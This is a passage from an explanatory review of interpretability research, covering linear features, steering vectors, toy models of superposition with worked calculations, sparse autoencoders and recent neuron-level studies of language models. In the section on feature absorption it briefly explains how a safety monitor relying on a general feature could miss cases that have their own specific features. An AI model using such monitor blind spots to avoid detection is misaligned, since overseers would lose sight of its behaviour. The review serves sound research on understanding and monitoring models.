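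*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

where each *v* is a feature's direction and each *a* is its strength.

Days of the week don't fit this neatly. According to Hewitt, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange days and months in rings, much as small networks arrange numbers in modular addition. Going from Monday to Tuesday is then a rotation, and no single direction runs through the week. A linear probe can still read the day. Suppose day *k* has the coordinates cos(2π*k*/7) and sin(2π*k*/7). The probe can give each candidate day *j* the score

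cos(2π*j*/7) × first coordinate + sin(2π*j*/7) × second coordinate = cos(2π(*k* − *j*)/7)

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and it is highest when *j* equals *k*. The rings are therefore evidence against the idea that every feature has its own direction, but not against using linear probes.

Hewitt's own experiments are a more direct challenge. They use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, much as Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello board. Hewitt found that one vector, added at four different strengths, steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing responses with a negative tone. If a vector's length represented intensity, adding more of the vector should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated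 third task, which violates the principle that features combine by addition.

One objection is that Hewitt used optimisation to find vectors with exactly these effects, so they may be nothing like the directions a model normally uses. Hewitt replies that other common ways of choosing vectors are no more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes these examples. The objection still has some force, because the experiments show that such directions exist but not how often a model uses them. Hewitt accepts that some features may be linear, and argues only that researchers shouldn't rely on features being linear.

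Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* started instead with steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. If such a vector represents its concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include that concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more than chance would explain. The fault could lie with the vectors or the autoencoder's features, but the two methods clearly don't identify the same directions.

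Successful vector addition is better evidence about representation in Othello-GPT than in a language model. Nanda and colleagues took their vectors from a probe trained only to read the board, so the vectors weren't chosen for their effect on moves. They could also check the network's predictions against the exact list of legal moves for the edited board. Researchers who make a language model sound more negative have no such list, and Hewitt's results show that a vector can change behaviour as intended without having one fixed meaning.

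## The superposition toy

Networks may represent features as directions. If each direction were a single neuron, researchers could list a model's features by listing its neurons. Some neurons in image classifiers come close, such as those that respond to curves or dog heads. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces observations of polysemantic neurons in machine learning back to 2016. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in brains "mixed selectivity".

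In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested one explanation for why many neurons respond to several features. In this explanation, a network has more useful features than neurons and stores them in superposition, as overlapping directions. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal for every feature it overlaps with. A network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

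The toy showed that small trained networks do store features in superposition. This encouraged researchers to expect superposition in language models too, and to treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of it. The expectation is reasonable, although it depends on assumptions built into the toy. But polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

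### Compressing and rebuilding features

The network receives a list *x* of *n* made-up features, compresses it into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and tries to rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that the network gives to one feature. The transpose *W*ᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, *b* is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

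sum over *i* of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature *i*.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the *m* most important features and ignoring the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are always active, but starts to store more than *m* features as they become sparser.

### Two features in one dimension

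The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability *p*, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1 when active. Each feature then has mean *p*/2 and mean square *p*/3.

The network could keep the first feature and drop the second, with *W* = [1, 0]. It rebuilds the first perfectly, and its best constant guess for the second is the mean, which it can supply through the bias. The expected squared error is the variance of the second feature:

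*p*/3 − (*p*/2)² = *p*/3 − *p*²/4

Or the network could give the features opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1] and *b* = 0. The single hidden number is then *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are

*x′*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*x′*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, the hidden number is negative and the outputs are again correct. The network makes errors only when both are active. For values of 0.8 and 0.3, it outputs 0.5 and 0, so both are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values.

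The squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. The smaller of two such values exceeds *t* with probability (1 − *t*)², so its density is 2(1 − *t*), and the mean of its square is

∫₀¹ 2*t*²(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability *p*², which gives an expected error of

*p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3

Sharing the dimension is better when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Dividing by *p* and rearranging gives 7*p*/12 < 1/3, or *p* < 4/7.

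| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Error when sharing | Error when keeping one | Keeping one ÷ sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 9.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 | 99.25 |

The advantage grows quickly because dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active, while sharing causes error only when both features are active. This depends on the ReLU. Without it, an active first feature would also produce a negative output for the second, and the error would be 2*p*/3, which is always more than the error from keeping one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, points out that any linear readout of the shared number leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do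 badly on a feature that the network has stored quite well.

Importance changes the threshold. If errors on the second feature count *I* times as much as errors on the first, with *I* no greater than 1, sharing costs (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 and dropping the second feature costs *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Sharing then wins when

*p* < 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*)

For a feature a tenth as important as the other, this is 0.16. An unimportant feature must be rare before representing it is worth the interference.

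These thresholds are specific to the set-up. Shi and colleagues use a version in which features are either on or off and the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, and they get a threshold of 1/2. The calculation also compares only two arrangements, and training may produce others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly, in a comment published with the original paper. He found a third solution, with both weights near 1/√2, when both features are common and important. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the outputs don't distinguish them. The expected error is again *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as keeping one feature and outputting the mean of the other.

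### Sharp changes and regular shapes

The error of each arrangement changes smoothly with *p*, but the best arrangement switches abruptly where two error curves cross. Elhage and colleagues also saw this in trained networks, when they trained ten for each combination of the two features' sparsity and the second feature's importance. The second feature was usually ignored, shared the dimension, or occupied it alone, and the boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp. They weren't sharp everywhere, and McGrath's solution showed that some of the changes are continuous.

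The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

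To study such shapes in larger networks, the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / sum over *j* of (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* scaled to length 1. For three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, the overlaps are −1/2, so *D* = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The features could in principle have had any values between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes:

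| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Overlap between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 or −0.81 |

The ReLU explains much of this. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap does no harm, because the ReLU turns the resulting negative output into zero. The first three shapes have only negative overlaps. In a pentagon, each feature also adds a little to its two neighbours, and the network removes this with a negative bias and slightly larger weights. The task resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another would spread out on a sphere.

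All the shapes fail on some inputs. If the three features of a triangle are equally active, their directions cancel out and the hidden numbers are all zero, as they are when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

The basic findings are easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated different parts of the work before it was published, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduced the two-feature case exactly and the larger pattern statistically. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, features must split into separate groups and spread out evenly within each. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network leaves out some features, from full superposition, in which it represents them all.

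But the details depend on the toy. Redwood's boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions. According to Shi and colleagues, a related toy with a quadratic objective tends to form one large group of overlapping features, while the ReLU network forms small shapes. Elhage and colleagues said the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

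"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports abrupt changes during training. A feature's share of a dimension could jump from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped at the same moment. The paper suggests that the smooth loss curves of larger models may consist of many such small jumps, but researchers can't test this with the toy model.

Interference might also help explain adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. An attacker can change many features a little so that their interference adds up on one output. As superposition formed in the toy model, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. The researchers hesitated to say how much interference contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

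### Features that occur together

The features in most of these experiments were independent, unlike real features, so Elhage and colleagues also tried features that were always active together. The network gave them perpendicular directions when there was room, and placed them side by side when there wasn't. With even less room, it merged two features *a* and *b* into the single direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 and lost the difference between them. It tended to place features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Such features interfere, but only one is active at a time, and the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero.

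In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the made-up features with words. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a large text collection and trained the same kind of network to compress and rebuild these lists. The true features were still known, but now they had realistic correlations.

Interference was often helpful in this toy. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so when "December" is active, its overlap with "Christmas" pushes the output in the right direction. Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, as in language models. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay brought them back.

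Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. A network that rebuilds each feature separately and filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it captures only the main patterns of correlation, they add up to the number of dimensions, which is much smaller. Weight decay therefore favours the second solution.

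In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged the features in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The regular shapes of the original toy are therefore one possible outcome of superposition, and probably a poor guide to how language models arrange related features.

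### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features is less than a language model has to do, because its layers also compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues built a separate toy for this, in which the network has to output the absolute value of each feature. The features now range from −1 to 1 when active, and the hidden layer has its own ReLU:

*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x*)

*y′* = ReLU(*W*₂*h* + *b*)

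Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), two neurons are enough to compute one absolute value exactly. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

The researchers then gave a network 100 features of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons. When features were always active, each neuron represented a single feature. When features were active 1% of the time, some neurons represented one important feature while others represented many less important ones. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

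"Toy Models of Superposition" traces part of one network's method. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂/2), and the network multiplies the result by 1/2 for the first output and by 2 for the second. If *x*₂ is −1 and *x*₁ is 0, the neuron's value is 1/2. The second output correctly receives 1, but the first receives an unwanted 1/4. If *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an unwanted 4. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever *x*₁ is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. This pattern accounted for most, but not all, of the unusual weights.

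The experiment shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but only for one simple function that treats each feature separately. Theory suggests that computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that combine pairs of on/off features. A layer with *m* neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with *m*. But if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any task in certain families, the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as *m*²/log *m*. The limit applies to whole families of tasks, so a particular task may need fewer neurons. A later toy model of compressed computation was harder to interpret than it first seemed.

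### What the toy assumes

Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features, more features than dimensions, and features of unequal importance because they believed real features have these properties. This is plausible. For example, most words have nothing to do with any particular person, and a language model may have information about more people than it has neurons. But these three conditions also make superposition worthwhile, so we can't learn from the toy whether they hold in a language model.

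By writing *h* = *Wx* into the toy's design, the researchers also assumed that each feature is a single number and that the network adds up the features' directions. Language models seem to place the days of the week on a ring, so the day of the week doesn't fit this design unless someone first decides which numbers describe it.

The goal of reconstruction may matter just as much. The toy's loss includes the error in every feature, weighted by importances that the researchers set. A language model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the next token, so it may use a feature without ever recovering its exact value, or ignore interference that doesn't affect the prediction.

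Elhage and colleagues offered some evidence from real networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more polysemantic neurons than earlier ones. Later layers probably detect rarer features, and the toy predicts more polysemanticity for rarer features. In their experience, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models were also extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if that layer distinguishes many rare meanings of the same token. These observations fit the toy but support it only weakly, because nobody had measured how sparse the features were or shown that they outnumbered the neurons.

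The researchers thought superposition itself, and the mix of polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning, would probably carry over to real models. They were much less certain about the shapes and the jumps during training.

A complete list of a model's features would help researchers show that the model lacks a particular harmful mechanism, but superposition makes such a list hard to produce. In the toy, penalizing hidden activity removed superposition but raised the loss. The researchers who built the toy expected this increase to be large in language models. The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and search for the overlapping directions after training, which researchers later used sparse autoencoders to do.

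### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons. Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder can recover all the features to a chosen accuracy. Neither condition involves neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that doesn't represent more features than it has neurons.

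A rotation is enough to show this. Suppose two neurons represent two features as

*n*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2

*n*₂ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so no information is lost. Adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by √2 gives *x*₁ exactly, and subtracting instead of adding gives *x*₂. In the residual stream, where no activation function acts on individual coordinates, there is little reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates. In an MLP layer, the activation function favours this alignment, so polysemantic neurons are more surprising there.

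A neuron can also come to represent two features by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep the two features together.

In other cases the neuron may have a single meaning that researchers have missed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that most neurons active for both senses of "bank" respond to the word itself, so counting them as evidence of superposition overstates its extent.

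The choice of method depends on the cause of the polysemanticity. If a layer has rotated its features, researchers can recover them by finding the right set of perpendicular directions. No such set exists if the layer has more features than dimensions, so researchers have to rely on sparsity to separate them. A list of polysemantic neurons can't show that a layer is in superposition. To show that, researchers would need to recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

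## Superposition tested in language models, from sparse autoencoders back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main attempt to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions. From 2023, researchers trained them on larger and larger language models, hoping to undo superposition and list each model's features. The SAEs found many recognisable features, but the lists were incomplete and depended on the researchers' choices. In 2026, several teams returned to individual neurons and found them much easier to interpret than the toy model had led researchers to expect. The clearest evidence of superposition in language models now comes from the residual stream.

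### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activity *x* at one place in a language model. It turns *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x′* = *Df* + *b*

Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the average of

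|*x* − *x′*|² + *λ* × (sum of all *f*ᵢ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at a time, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The toy model of superposition packed many features into a few dimensions. An SAE is meant to reverse this, so *f* is usually many times longer than *x*.

The penalty is necessary because, with more directions than dimensions, the same activity has many descriptions. In the toy model's triangle, for example, three directions in a plane add up to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 describe the same point. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, which is 1 for the first description and 2.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which in this case is the true one.

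This only works if the toy model's assumptions about features hold. An SAE produces a list of directions either way, so the list alone is not evidence of superposition.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They chose it as the simplest language model they "profoundly" didn't understand, since Elhage and colleagues had already analysed one-layer networks without MLPs. They looked for more features than neurons because they believed the MLP layer was in superposition.

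Their main SAE had 4,096 features. Some responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences or to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The neurons were much harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code or to deception.

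The Golden Gate experiment is good evidence that this direction affects behaviour as its label suggests. Outside language, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to extract far more meaningful features from a trained chess network than from one with random weights. Researchers found the Dallas–Texas–Austin steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a tracing method that uses close relatives of SAEs.

The list of 34 million features was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

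### Splitting and absorption

Features split as SAEs get larger. If a model had a fixed set of features, this splitting should mostly stop once an SAE was large enough to find them all. Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for base64 where a larger one had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. All of these are reasonable descriptions, but which of them appear depends on the dictionary size the researchers choose.

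*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a more troublesome effect. A feature may seem to respond to every word that starts with S but fail on "short", because a feature for the word "short" activates in its place.

This happens because training penalizes the total strength of the active features. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and "is the word *short*" by a perpendicular direction *w*, both of length 1. On "short", the activity is *s* + *w*. An SAE with the directions *s* and *w* needs two active features of strength 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with the directions *s* and (*s* + *w*)/√2 needs only its second feature, at a strength of about 1.41. The two SAEs do equally well on every other word that starts with S. Training therefore favors the second SAE, even though its "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

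Absorption can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". A safety monitor that relies on the more general feature could miss cases that have their own, more specific features. Most experiments with the original toy model of superposition used independent features, so they gave researchers little reason to expect this problem.

### What the SAE leaves out

No SAE rebuilds a language model's activity perfectly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variation. Researchers often test how much the missing part matters by putting the rebuilt activity back into the model and measuring the model's loss.

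Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the usual way of reporting such tests makes SAEs look better than they are. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in training take the most computing power. By this measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert loss to computing power accurately, but that the point seemed right.

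Larger SAEs might reduce the error, but part of it may come from activity that isn't sparse. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues propose that the residual stream also contains a small set of directions that are constantly active and matter to the model's calculations. An SAE would have to describe these directions with features that are almost always active, and researchers do often find such features.

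### Features in random networks

A basic check for any interpretability method is to apply it to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

They then had another language model explain each feature from examples of text that activated it. They scored each explanation by how well that language model could use it to tell which passages had the activating words correctly marked. In the larger models, explanations of features from random copies scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, they replaced the vector for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

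The explanations of random networks could still have been right. A random network turns the same word into roughly similar activity each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Text is also sparse to begin with, because most words are rare. In a small demonstration, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a random MLP, and much of the sparse structure remained.

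The trained models did differ from the random copies in one respect. Features in their later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while features in the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. The test that worked in that small model was therefore much less informative in larger ones.

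### A practical test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only part of the gap. The team then made SAEs a lower priority.

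The comparison favours linear probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. SAEs need no labels, so they may still help when researchers don't know which concept matters. But if the SAEs had found the model's own basic features, a few of them should have been enough to express harmful intent easily. The failure could mean that the model doesn't represent harmful intent so simply, or that the SAEs missed or split the relevant features.

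### Superposition and scaling laws

The toy model was better at predicting the effects of model size. As language models get larger, their loss falls roughly as a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to investigate whether superposition could explain this.

Varying the weight decay changed how many features the network stored. With little superposition, the loss came mainly from features the network left out, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from interference between them. This loss was roughly proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, for many distributions of feature frequencies.

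Geometry explains the 1/*m*. If a vector in *m* dimensions has length 1, the squares of its overlaps with any *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/*m*. Two random directions therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. Interference contributes to the loss through squared overlaps, so doubling the number of dimensions should halve this part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open language models. They treated tokens as the features, since a model has to represent its whole vocabulary in far fewer dimensions. The overlaps between the tokens' output directions shrank roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on width fell as *m* to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1, so doubling the width reduces that part to about 53% of its value.

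The result is impressive because the toy model predicted a number, not just a resemblance. It doesn't settle the cause of scaling laws, since wider models usually have more layers too, and other theories can also predict power laws. The result concerns directions in the residual stream, so it doesn't show whether individual MLP neurons mix unrelated features.

### Circuits made of neurons

An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

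MLP output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, which changes with the text, and *w*ᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had often used the individual coordinates of this sum as the "neurons". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the activations themselves. This is a fairer test, because the activation function encourages features to line up with neurons, not with the coordinates of the sum.

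They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". To test a circuit, they kept its parts and replaced all other parts of the same kind with their average activity. They scored the model by its preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, and calculated

faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with no parts) / (score of full model − score with no parts)

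Circuits made of neuron activations needed about a hundredth as many parts as circuits made of output coordinates, but they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. When the researchers adopted a better method of estimating each part's influence, neuron circuits became as small as SAE circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1, the score of a perfect circuit.

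Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs on this task had therefore come from a poor choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas–Texas–Austin study with neurons and found small groups that linked a city to its state. Changing these groups' activity changed the model's answer. These experiments support using neurons to trace a particular behaviour more than they support the idea that each neuron has one meaning, because neurons in a small circuit can still do unrelated things elsewhere.

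### A second look at the founding example

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata made the broader claim that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the best-known example in 2019, in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

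Elhage and colleagues had also pointed to InceptionV1, whose later layers contain many polysemantic neurons. Cammarata attributes these to the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With architectural improvements that are now standard, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions ranging in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly interpretable. The smaller networks used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated concepts in one neuron.

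When the toy network in Elhage and colleagues' study had too little room for features that always occurred together, it also merged them.

In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related ones, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call such a neuron polysemantic, though its history explains how the things it detects are related.

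Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one thing. Even so, it contrasts sharply with 2023, when an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### Measuring what neurons do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who, like Cammarata, work at the interpretability company Goodfire, provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like OLMoE, routes each token through a few of many experts. They first kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

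This helps explain why neurons had looked confusing, since a list of everything that activates a neuron includes many weak activations that hardly affect the model. But Bushnaq's warning about SAEs applies here too, because a small percentage increase in loss can undo the gains from a lot of training.

The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the parts of the model that caused and used them. Most neurons had only one such group or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

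- A judge model used the description to tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off.
- Text written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

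Random text makes the first test fairly easy. The second test is more convincing because a description must predict how active the neuron is at each token, and the model must be able to use that prediction. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which have little in common, but it makes the token "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

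Their finding removes one reason to call a neuron polysemantic, but it doesn't make the model's knowledge easy to locate. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also outperformed SAEs in the Google DeepMind study.

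### More neurons in larger models

A study of one model can't show how neurons change with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the activation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test kept as few neurons per token as possible without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

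| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with each neuron having one clear meaning, since a larger model may use more concepts at a time. But even if each neuron is simple, 286,000 of them for one token are too many for a person to follow, which makes it hard to read a model's whole computation. A single behaviour can involve far fewer neurons, as in Arora and colleagues' circuits.

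inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% reported by Tigges and colleagues, who had left one expert that is always in use untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other models that use experts, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

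Neurons don't seem to be the best units in every network either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, the directions along which activity varies most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than individual neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the architecture may matter here too. Nobody outside the leading companies can check their newest models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that the Goodfire results may not apply to those models, but expects at least some to transfer.

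### Superposition in the residual stream

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. Linsefors expects a well-trained model with no capacity to spare to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because it typically has fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons and every layer has to use it to pass information to later ones. Superposition in both places would also cause too much interference.

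Part of Linsefors's evidence comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which breaks up a model's parameters instead of its activity. Linsefors points out that the method found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons, whereas computation in superposition should produce more. This argument holds only if the method found all the components.

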